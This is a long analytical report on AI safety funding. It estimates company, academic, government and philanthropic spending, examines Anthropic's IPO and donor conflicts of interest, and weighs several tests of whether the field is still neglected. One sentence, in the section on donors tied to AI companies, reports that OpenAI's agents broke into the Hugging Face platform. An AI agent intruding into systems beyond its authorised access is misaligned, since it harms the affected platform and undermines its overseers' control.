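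A company that spends $100 million on RLHF could defend counting anywhere from none to all of it as safety spending. It could count all of it because the training makes the model less likely to help with a crime, or none because it would have spent the money anyway to sell the product. It could also count only what its safety team spends, but then moving ten engineers to another department would change the total even if their work stayed the same.

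What would have happened anyway matters most in judging neglectedness. If customers will not buy a model that ignores instructions, companies will pay to fix that without donors' help. One reply to the 2020 post went further, suggesting that weak alignment would hold back capabilities and so give companies enormous incentives to solve the problem. But companies have less reason to pay for research on failures that appear only in far more capable systems, and a solution that works for today's chatbots might not work for those systems.

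The amounts that the counts could leave out are now much larger than the estimates for the field. Anthropic's research budget is about $19.5 billion a year, so its safety research would come to $195 million if it were 1% of that budget and $975 million if it were 5%.

### How much the omissions change the totals

Counting this work has a modest effect on Farquhar's $6.56 million total for 2016 under most assumptions. In the academic example, 1,300 people at $100,000 each cost about $130 million in 2020. If this research grew by a third a year, as ETO's count of safety articles did, it cost about $42 million in 2016, more than six times Farquhar's total. But to judge how much useful work was already under way, the $42 million is discounted by 80% to 98%, which leaves between $0.8 million and $8 million.

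For companies, the calculation takes the same 1% to 5% of the $226 million that DeepMind and OpenAI spent in 2016, then subtracts the $1.45 million that Farquhar already counted for them. Government institutes add nothing for that year, and any research grants from public agencies are already in the academic figure.

For 2026, the academic figure assumes that growth continued at the same rate. The company figure covers only Anthropic, after subtracting about $12 million for the 40 people in McAleese's count. The government figure starts with Britain's institute, where McAleese listed 50 people. They would cost $15 million at $300,000 each, but the institute's yearly budget is about $80 million, so the headcount leaves out at least $65 million. Adding the institute's new money over three years and the American, Canadian and Australian institutes raises this to about $140 million.

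| Omitted work | Added to $6.56m for 2016 | Added to $100–300m for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University research, discounted by 80–98% | $0.8–8m | $14–140m |
| Government institutes | 0 | $65–140m |
| Company research, at 1–5% of spending | $0.8–10m | $180–960m |
| **New total** | **$8–25m** | **$360m–1.5bn** |

Including the omitted work would multiply the 2016 total by between 1.25 and almost 4, which lowers the neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' rubric from 8.4 to between 7.2 and 8.2. It would multiply the 2026 total by about four or five, which lowers the score from between 5 and 6 to between 3.6 and 4.9. Anthropic alone accounts for at least half of the 2026 increase, and the estimate of its spending depends on an assumed percentage.

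## Philanthropic money in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic grants are easier to count than company research because most funders publish some information about their giving. In mid-2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who want to raise or give money, covered eleven funders, whose grants add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Manifund's 1 November edition of the bulletin covers thirteen funders, and the totals are $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

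The table uses the November figures for 2025. The earlier edition's were almost the same, with Coefficient Giving at $400 million.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, mid-year edition | 2026, November edition | Basis of the November figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | $1bn | its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | $200m | a target on a page it later removed |
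| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m | $250m | a guess |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $100m | its own upper limit for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | not listed | $100m | a plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | $64m | recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20m | $45m | its own forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | about $10m a year | $40m | private communications |
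| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | $20m | a guess |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $4m | $11m | grants so far, scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | not listed | $10m | €50m pledged over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | $8m | donations so far, scaled up to a full year |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1m | about $3m a year | $4m | an estimate |

The total for 2026 barely changed between editions because large revisions cancelled out. Manifund, which runs an online platform for funding projects, cut its figure for Longview by $150 million and added more than $200 million elsewhere.

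### Checking the largest rows

Coefficient Giving's own figures support the amount in its row. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

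Manifund gets a higher figure for 2025 by adding up two public lists of grants, one totalling $324 million for work on advanced AI and the other $85 million for global catastrophic risks more generally. The public lists leave out some large grants, such as $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

The forecast for 2026 does not fit easily with Coefficient's expected total giving. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected the organisation to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including biosecurity, which had already received more than $150 million by September. Either the $2 billion estimate was too low or the two figures count multi-year commitments differently.

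Many of the commitments pay for several years of work. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three. Averaging three years of grants, as 80,000 Hours does, would put Coefficient's AI safety funding for 2026 at about $510 million, half the headline figure.

Even so, on these numbers philanthropists provided much more money than governments in 2025. The earlier near-tie relied on a much lower figure for Coefficient, whose own total for 2024 and 2025 is $519 million.

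Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 total at about $350 million by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. This assumes that the second half of the year would match the first and that the increase did not come from adding older grants to the website late. Longview's hiring materials gave a target of $200 million, and it later said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

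The $60 million figure for Longview in 2025 comes from a member of its staff. Longview reported directing more than $75 million to all its causes that year. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its funds, gives a total of over $50 million, which includes work on nuclear weapons.

The row for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, is the least certain of the large ones. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme covers the safety of AI models, but also biological and computer security and AI's effects on young people, so much of the $250 million may fall outside AI safety as most estimators define it.

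Most of the OpenAI Foundation's other grants clearly fall outside AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The zero for 2025 counts only AI safety grants. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes a $50 million fund for local nonprofits, which followed another of the same size in 2025.

### Overlaps and growth since 2016

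Some money appears in more than one row. BlueDot, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. If all of that $29 million and all the money from Lightcone, BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor were also counted in other rows, removing the overlap would lower the 2026 total by about $97 million, or 5%.

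The bulletin also omits the Future of Life Institute's grants, which came to $7 million in 2025, and the chip company Nvidia's promise of computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for safety and security research in Britain.

Taking the $1.6 million for company researchers out of Farquhar's $6.56 million and counting grants when funders awarded them, as the bulletin does, gives a comparable total of about $8.2 million for 2016. Philanthropic funding grew 69-fold from 2016 to 2025. If the forecasts hold, it will have grown about 227-fold by the end of 2026, an average of 72% a year since 2016.

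Wider definitions explain little of this growth. Farquhar left out near-term policy work, while several of the bulletin's funders support policy, biosecurity or research on whether AI systems have feelings. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year went to AI. Removing 14% of that fund's 2026 figure, half of Macroscopic's and all of the OpenAI Foundation's would leave about $1.54 billion of the $1.85 billion total. Even if half of the total fell outside Farquhar's definition, funding would be more than 110 times its 2016 level.

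The 2026 total is also at least six times the $100–300 million that 80,000 Hours' headcount implies. Grants that pay for later years account for part of the difference. The money also buys things a headcount does not reflect, such as computing power and the higher salaries that Coefficient encourages its grantees to offer.

### The July 2026 inflow model

Much larger sums could follow from the rising value of AI companies. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, built a scenario model of how much of this wealth might reach the field by 2035. It can be written as

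money for safety each year = wealth × share owners can sell × share they pay out each year × share going to AI safety.

The wealth is what the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders hold for charity. Most of it is in company shares, so the liquidity step counts the money only once the owners can sell. The payout step accounts for donors giving gradually, and the next step subtracts what they give to other causes. The model then compares the result with the field's capacity, or how much its organisations and staff could spend responsibly.

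| Year | Funding | What the field could use |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22bn | the baseline |
| 2027 | $0.41bn | not stated |
| 2028 | $6.84bn | $0.92bn |
| 2033 | about $6.84bn | enough to absorb all of it |
| 2035 | about $6.84bn | $14.86bn |

Funding rises almost seventeenfold in 2028 because, in the model, both groups of shares become saleable that year. It then stays flat while capacity grows by an average of 49% a year. About $20 billion goes unused between 2028 and 2032. Donors would have to hold that money back, spread it out or spend it on expanding the field.

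The result depends heavily on how much donors care about AI safety. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation has $221.5 billion, nearly three times the founders' $78.3 billion, but supplies less of the annual funding ($3.17 billion against $3.68 billion). That is about 1.4% of the foundation's wealth each year and 4.7% of the founders'. If both paid out 10% a year and could sell all their holdings, AI safety would need to receive 14% of the foundation's giving and 47% of the founders' to reach these amounts, and neither has promised such a share.

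The 2025 baseline is about 40% of the bulletin's total. Chuzeville counts what he calls strict AI safety, which probably excludes some of the security, policy and training work in the bulletin. But Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 is by itself larger than the baseline. Coefficient published that figure two months after the model came out, so the baseline may also be based on incomplete grant records.

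The $0.41 billion for 2027 is even further from funders' own plans, at less than a quarter of the $1.8 billion they expected to give in 2026. The core of the model counts only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, so it seems to leave out growth at Coefficient, Longview and the other existing funders. If those funders kept giving $1.6 billion a year on top of the model's figures, funding would rise from about $2 billion in 2027 to $8.4 billion in 2028, a fourfold increase instead of a seventeenfold one.

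The model's capacity for 2028 is also only half of what funders expect to commit in 2026. Commitments can run for several years, so this does not prove the capacity figure wrong. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is its staff's time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, the field could take more money fairly soon if funders hired enough grantmakers, but finding researchers might take much longer. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast, and invites challenges to its assumptions.

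### The new wealth and Anthropic's public offering

The broader estimates of AI wealth come from an essay by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, put the assets available for charity at about $370 billion:

- $220 billion from the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, then worth $850 billion
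- $90 billion from Anthropic's seven co-founders, assuming that they owned 13% of a $900 billion company and gave away 80% of their shares
- $60 billion from Anthropic's employees and the company's matching gifts

Spending 10% of this each year would be $37 billion. If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, it would be around $100 billion. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger used the same model to suggest giving of about $40 billion a year once both companies had gone public. These totals cover all charitable causes, and AI safety may get only a small part.

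Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, but very little of that went to people who might donate it. According to Anthropic (2026), existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, for about $2 billion, and the company sold the rest. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives a closing price of $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 by 23 November.

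| Source | Approximate value | What is settled | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has transferred 5% of its shares | recipients and timing |
| Employees' gifts | $23bn in pledges and $53bn in matching shares, at $95 | about half of the staff take part in the scheme | when the money reaches charities |
| Founders' pledge | $112bn at $83 | a public statement of intent | amounts, recipients and timing |
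| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn at OpenAI's May valuation | the foundation owns the stake | how fast it spends and on what |

The founders' pledge is the least binding. Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Its estimated value has changed quickly. In October, before the offering, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued all the founders' shares at about $99 billion, but at the offering price the pledge alone was worth more than that. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell, though they can probably sell some shares after about six months.

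Employees are closer to giving, but Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Some of this money will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors recommend grants later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so a completed gift may take years to reach a working charity.

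The Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable for giving the money away. There is little sign that the fund will pay for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company does its safety research internally because the work also has commercial value. It suggests the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, and gives the effect of AI on jobs as an example.

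Even a modest share of this wealth would matter to a field this size. If the founders paid out 10% of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. At the model's much higher rate, 4.7% of the $112 billion, the figure would be $5.3 billion.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

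Many of the new donors would owe their fortunes to the companies that safety researchers study. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that Anthropic's staff might favour alignment research, tests that feed into the company's own safety policy and moderate proposals for regulation, all of which help Anthropic look responsible. Groups that campaign to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, would probably receive little, as would MIRI.

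This could happen even if donors act in good faith, because many people at safety nonprofits and at Anthropic already know each other and think alike. Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for AI safety at Open Philanthropy in 2016, now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy. The policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

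So far the worry rests mostly on predictions, because few employees have been able to give on a large scale. The director of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests, but Coefficient could also have refused because it disagrees with PauseAI's strategy. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so the company's money can support regulation, though perhaps only regulation it already favours.

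Some nonprofits protect themselves by refusing certain donations. The testing group METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Astralis refuses donations from the major AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from the companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI have published no policy on gifts from the companies' staff. A strict policy is easier to keep when other donors can cover the budget, so it may become harder to keep if AI wealth becomes the field's dominant source of money.

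Existing funders have also tried to separate their grants from their investments. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and their spokesperson said they had moved the stake to an unnamed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." When Coefficient and its main backers invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they now give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default.

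New donors could also make the field less dependent on a single funder. Coefficient supplied 72% of the bulletin's total for 2025 and expects to supply 54% in 2026, and it has publicly asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. More funders would help only if they made their own judgements, and many may instead give their money to Coefficient or to advisers with similar views. Wenar sees an advantage in the new donors' background, since people who work in AI know more about making their own industry safer than about most other causes.

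Safety funding's dependence on share prices is a separate problem. Researchers from METR and Redwood investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. TNW argues that if such work comes to rely on AI fortunes, a fall in the market will cut the budget for examining AI companies just when the need for it grows. For now, most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so its grantees are less exposed to such a fall than future ones might be.

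Charities would be unlikely to have to return donations from Anthropic's staff, as many did after FTX collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. But the value of the donations charities hope to receive can change quickly. Between the close of Anthropic's first day of trading and 23 November, the founders' pledge lost about $13 billion in value, seven times what the bulletin expects all its funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

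## Whether and when AI safety stopped being neglected

People began to doubt that AI safety was neglected when it had far less money than the roughly $1.85 billion funders expect to commit in 2026. In 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum reported hearing from several informed people that the field was no longer neglected, or soon would not be, though equally informed people disagreed. The member asked what it would look like for AI safety to stop being neglected, and got incompatible answers. Some people compared it with other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change. One person's test was whether the field had promising solutions that would be ready in time, but another reader objected that the chance of success is part of tractability rather than neglectedness.

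Most of what people have meant by the question fits into five tests, which give different dates.

| Test | When AI safety passed it |
|---|---|
| Total money reaches a stated threshold | 2022 for $100 million a year, 2026 for $1 billion |
| Safety spending is substantial next to capability investment | not yet |
| Money is in proportion to the danger, compared with other global risks | no single date; close to pandemics in 2026 |
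| Good projects can find money | around 2017, then again by 2024 after a setback in 2022, with large exceptions |
| No important part of the field is empty | not yet, though some parts have filled up |

### Thresholds for total spending

80,000 Hours' scoring system doesn't set a level of spending at which a field stops being neglected, but earlier debates suggest a few. Gaensbauer guessed that the field could have used $10–25 million in 2016, and thought nobody had a plan for spending even $100 million. Critch thought a thousandth of humanity's effort would be reasonable, which was about $75 billion a year. On 80,000 Hours' scale, spending of $1 billion a year would lower AI safety's neglectedness score by four points compared with 2017, enough for the organisation to treat the change as fairly reliable.

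| Annual amount | First year in which awards exceeded it |
|---|---|
| $25 million | 2019 at the latest |
| $100 million | 2022 |
| $1 billion | 2026, if funders' forecasts hold |
| $75 billion | not yet |

The 2022 date holds even without the FTX Future Fund's $32 million, because that year's total would still have been about $120 million, including company safety teams.

Researchers spend money later than funders award it. At $100,000 to $300,000 per person, the field's 400 people in 2022 cost $40–120 million and its 1,100 people in 2025 cost $110–330 million, so actual spending probably passed $100 million between those years. It may not pass $1 billion until 2027 or later, because many of the 2026 grants cover several years. Counting company research broadly could make that date earlier.

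### Safety next to capabilities

Safety spending has roughly kept pace with AI investment in general, but probably not with research spending at the leading laboratories. All the philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026 is less than a tenth of Anthropic's research budget. The best-known target, proposed by Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors, is to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. For Anthropic alone that would be $6.5 billion, three and a half times that philanthropic total.

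Donors could not close that gap, and a company could widen it again by raising its research budget. The test is therefore more useful for judging whether AI companies do enough than for deciding whether another donation would do an unusual amount of good.

### Other global risks

Comparing AI safety with work on other dangers requires estimating the size of each danger as well as the funding to address it. The table divides each field's funding by Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of the chance that the danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

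| Danger | Ord's estimate | Money per year | Money per percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | $1.85 billion | $185 million |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% | about $1 billion | about $300 million |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | about $2.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Climate change | 0.1% | $1.9 trillion | $19 trillion |

The amounts measure different things. The AI figure is expected philanthropic commitments. The pandemic figure is a rough estimate from the 2023 forum discussion, adjusted for how useful the money was. The nuclear figure covers only the US Energy Department's programmes against the spread of nuclear weapons and materials in the mid-2020s. The climate figure, the Climate Policy Initiative's total for 2023, includes solar farms, electric cars and other investments, some of which people would have made anyway.

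Even if only 1% of climate finance counted, climate change would still receive about a thousand times as much money per point of risk as AI. The gap between AI and pandemics is much smaller. Based on the $100–300 million implied by 80,000 Hours' headcount, AI safety gets at most a tenth as much per point as pandemic work. Using 2026 commitments raises that to about 60%, and AI safety would match pandemic work at about $3 billion a year.

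Coefficient Giving favours AI safety over biosecurity by more than Ord's estimates suggest. It committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, and between five and six times as much to AI safety each year. Ord puts the risk from AI at three times the risk from pandemics. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, a donor who shares his estimates and considers only Coefficient's grants should give the next dollar to biosecurity. But governments also spend heavily on pandemics, which strengthens the case for favouring AI.

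The result depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours cites, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, put it at 0.38%. At 0.38%, AI safety funding in 2026 comes to nearly $5 billion per percentage point of risk. Someone that sceptical about AI might also think Ord's estimate for pandemics is too high, so AI safety and pandemics could still rank in the same order.

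Pandemic preparedness also has a published target. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on it. AI safety has no equivalent. The closest is McAleese's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted the field to give safety research higher priority, according to 80,000 Hours. This supports the view that AI safety received too little attention for its importance, though the survey came before most of the recent growth in funding.

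One participant in the forum discussion set a much higher standard, under which a problem is no longer neglected when governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and tens of thousands of people work on strategy and laws alone, as with climate change or American military power. AI safety would still count as neglected by that standard even if its funding grew tenfold.

### Whether good projects still go unfunded

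FLI funded about 12% of its applicants in 2015, but with Open Philanthropy's top-up it could pay for every proposal that reviewers ranked among the strongest. By 2017 Wiblin thought money was more plentiful than researchers. The shortage of money for well-regarded technical projects may therefore have ended while the whole field was spending about $10 million a year.

The funding shortage returned in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. The fund had encouraged people to leave other jobs for AI safety, so more people were now competing for the remaining money. A project that could have found a funder that summer might have failed to find one a few months later.

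Coefficient Giving does not publish an acceptance rate, so its current standards are hard to judge from outside. The best evidence comes from the expansion of its technical safety team, which tripled in size and raised its grants from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who makes grants there, thought the additional grants did about as much good per dollar as the earlier ones, according to a post on the blog The Counterfactual. If the team had already been funding all the best projects in 2024, the additional grants should have done less good per dollar.

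Some of the good projects may not have existed in 2024, and Hazell was judging his own team's work. But Tyler John, a former grantmaker at the organisation, also said that proposals good enough to fund had sometimes waited too long or been rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly. In both accounts, money was available but the projects lacked a grantmaker's attention.

Coefficient has since tried to speed up its grantmaking. Most grants now need the approval of only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for the institute he founded to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. It has also made larger grants. More than half of the grants over $20 million that it has ever given to work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Larger grants let a small staff give away more money, but they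 do little to help a new group that needs $50,000.

Coefficient has more than $1 billion to commit, but its grantmakers' time is scarce. It still expects to turn down many proposals, "even good ones", so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

The funder will not support some other projects at all. By January 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna that supplies most of the money, had stopped funding many right-leaning think tanks and several groups connected with MIRI and LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish. As a private foundation, it also cannot pay for election campaigns. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures gives to AI safety. If that is right, donors without these limits can still fund some of the best projects.

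Smaller funders cover part of this gap. Manifund describes several that specialise in fast grants to individuals and new projects, and its own platform can make a grant in days. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was in transition in mid-2026, has focused on grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for such work. A researcher with a cheap, conventional project therefore has several places to apply, but a political group outside the United States may have very few.

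### The supply of people

Applications to training programmes have grown much faster than the field. Transformer reported in 2025 that applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. By McAleese's counts, the number of technical safety staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025, from 300 to 600. If MATS is typical, the number of applicants per existing job rose about tenfold in three years.

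That is strong evidence that many people want to enter AI safety, but weak evidence about how many would do good research. MATS also became better known, and some people may have applied several times. Universities report the same interest. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, told Transformer that "Academia is not hurting for students."

Organisations nevertheless say they cannot find the people they need. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. A founder has to choose a problem, hire staff and persuade others to cooperate, and a few months of supervised research may not teach those skills. So there can be too few founders and too many junior applicants at the same time.

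Poor hiring could make the shortage look worse than it is. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that safety organisations often give recruitment to staff with little experience of it, who choose people they already know because they are unsure how to recognise a good candidate. If this is common, organisations may be rejecting some of the talent they need.

The Counterfactual's 2026 post argues that a field of a few thousand people cannot absorb billions of dollars in research funding. It estimates that AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers and proposes training more. It also calls for programmes for managers, recruiters and communicators, because most training has been for researchers. The first residency for such generalists was planned for just 15 to 30 people.

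The same post suggests hiring senior researchers from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year. At the higher salary, $1 billion would pay about 1,000 of them for a year, almost as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. Money could therefore buy much more research if enough of these researchers were willing to move, but the post gives no evidence of how many would be.

Its other proposals avoid the shortage of researchers by spending on films, advertising, lobbying and elections, where large industries already know how to use the money. American voters in a spring 2026 poll ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues, and the post argues that politicians will not act until voters care more. But being able to spend $1 billion on a campaign does not show that the money would change policy. The field's largest media project so far, a documentary about AI, made $713,480 in American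 cinemas, equivalent to about 64,000 tickets. A much cheaper way to find out would be to follow one reader's suggestion of asking for $1 million to test messages for six months and then deciding whether to spend $100 million.

### Crowded and empty parts of the field

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, is the usual example of a crowded area. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and there was free pizza. Researchers in the older field of natural language processing complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed it on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

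Crowding does harm if those people could have done something more useful. In a reply to Braun (2026) on *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers would otherwise have worked on. Braun had complained that jobs and funding reward unambitious research. Shlegeris was glad that some ambitious theoretical work had happened, but could not think of other ambitious directions that deserved stronger incentives. The two could agree that few people do such research and still disagree about whether it is neglected.

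Political funding for AI safety in the United States went from nearly nothing to substantial in about a year. The Counterfactual reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about 340 times the $310,000 from the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, by October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported the same trend.

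That money may not last beyond the elections, and campaign donations do not replace year-round lobbying. Some of the money comes from Anthropic, so groups whose proposals Anthropic dislikes may still have very little funding for political work.

Funders are now looking for projects in some of the more neglected areas. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. This is more than Farquhar's estimate of spending across the whole field in 2016, though whether it ends the neglect of this subject depends on who applies.

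In October 2025, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, made the broadest argument for leaving the crowded areas. He wanted more people to work on questions such as the welfare of AI systems, the use of AI to seize political power, and the governance of space. He thought a person moving into one of these areas would generally do more good than one more person in technical safety or safety policy. AI safety had fellowships to train newcomers, and some employers offered technical researchers starting packages of about $1 million a year, including shares. The other areas had almost nothing comparable.

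MacAskill acknowledged that few organisations could yet employ people on these questions, and compared the situation to AI takeover risk in about 2014, when AI safety consisted of little more than MIRI and FHI. He also recognised that his argument would seem weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since to them almost nothing else would matter as much.

A year later he made a similar case to donors. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and Mia Taylor discussed problems beyond AI takeover and the possibility of paying AI systems to do some of the work. If AI labour became good enough, a donor could fund work in an area where no one was working without first finding researchers, and the main constraint would again be money rather than people.

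Skilled people may also be concentrated in one place. *Have we already lost* (2026) estimates that Anthropic employs a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, whereas in 2024 it had the largest share but not a majority. Of the 604 technical safety staff McAleese listed, only 40 (7%) worked at Anthropic. For both to be right, Anthropic's researchers would have to be far more skilled than average. More likely, McAleese missed many of them, or the weighting reflects a high opinion of one company's staff. If most of the best people do work at Anthropic, research that doesn't interest the company could remain neglected however large the field becomes.

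### How people reach opposite verdicts from the same figures

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that far fewer people were working on alignment than outsiders thought. He acknowledged that the field looked well funded and full of people from a distance, and he did not claim that it lacked money, but he thought the research under way was not on track to solve the problem. Someone could accept the 2022 figures, including about 400 people and more than $100 million in grants, and still agree with him if they counted only work that seemed likely to succeed.

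One reader on LessWrong replied to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that Aschenbrenner seemed at least as confused about the difficulties as the researchers he criticised. The reader doubted that money and better machine learning talent would solve alignment. This objection is to Aschenbrenner's view of tractability and leaves open whether the field was too small.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours compared the few thousand people working on AI safety with the staff of environmental organisations and concluded that the field was still neglected. MacAskill instead asked where the next person should go, and compared AI safety with areas that had almost nobody working on them. Both can be right, because AI safety can be small compared with environmental protection and still have many more people than space governance.

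The choice of comparison also explains why Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, still regards the problem as neglected. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. It finds basic problems in AI that "no one owns". By that standard, the field needs particular institutions, and a large total budget does not show that they exist.

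One participant in the forum discussion suggested that people who call AI safety "no longer neglected" might mean only that it has stopped being the best choice for everyone regardless of their skills. In 2016, a talented biologist might have concluded that almost any useful job in AI safety was worth more than a good one in biosecurity. Now that the field has more than a thousand people, that biologist has much better reason to stay in biology, even if AI safety as a whole still deserves far more money.

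Another participant recommended dropping the word "neglected" in this case, because growth can make a problem easier to work on as well as less neglected. A researcher who joins today can learn from mentors, use established methods and find colleagues, none of which was easy in 2014. That could offset some of the loss from joining later.

Funding could also fall again, as it did in 2022, which would undermine any date based on money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported that Claude had put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash would hurt the field's existing funders as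 well as the new donors from Anthropic and OpenAI. Another comment suggested that this might matter less than it seems, because a crash would probably mean slower progress in AI, which would make the money less urgent.
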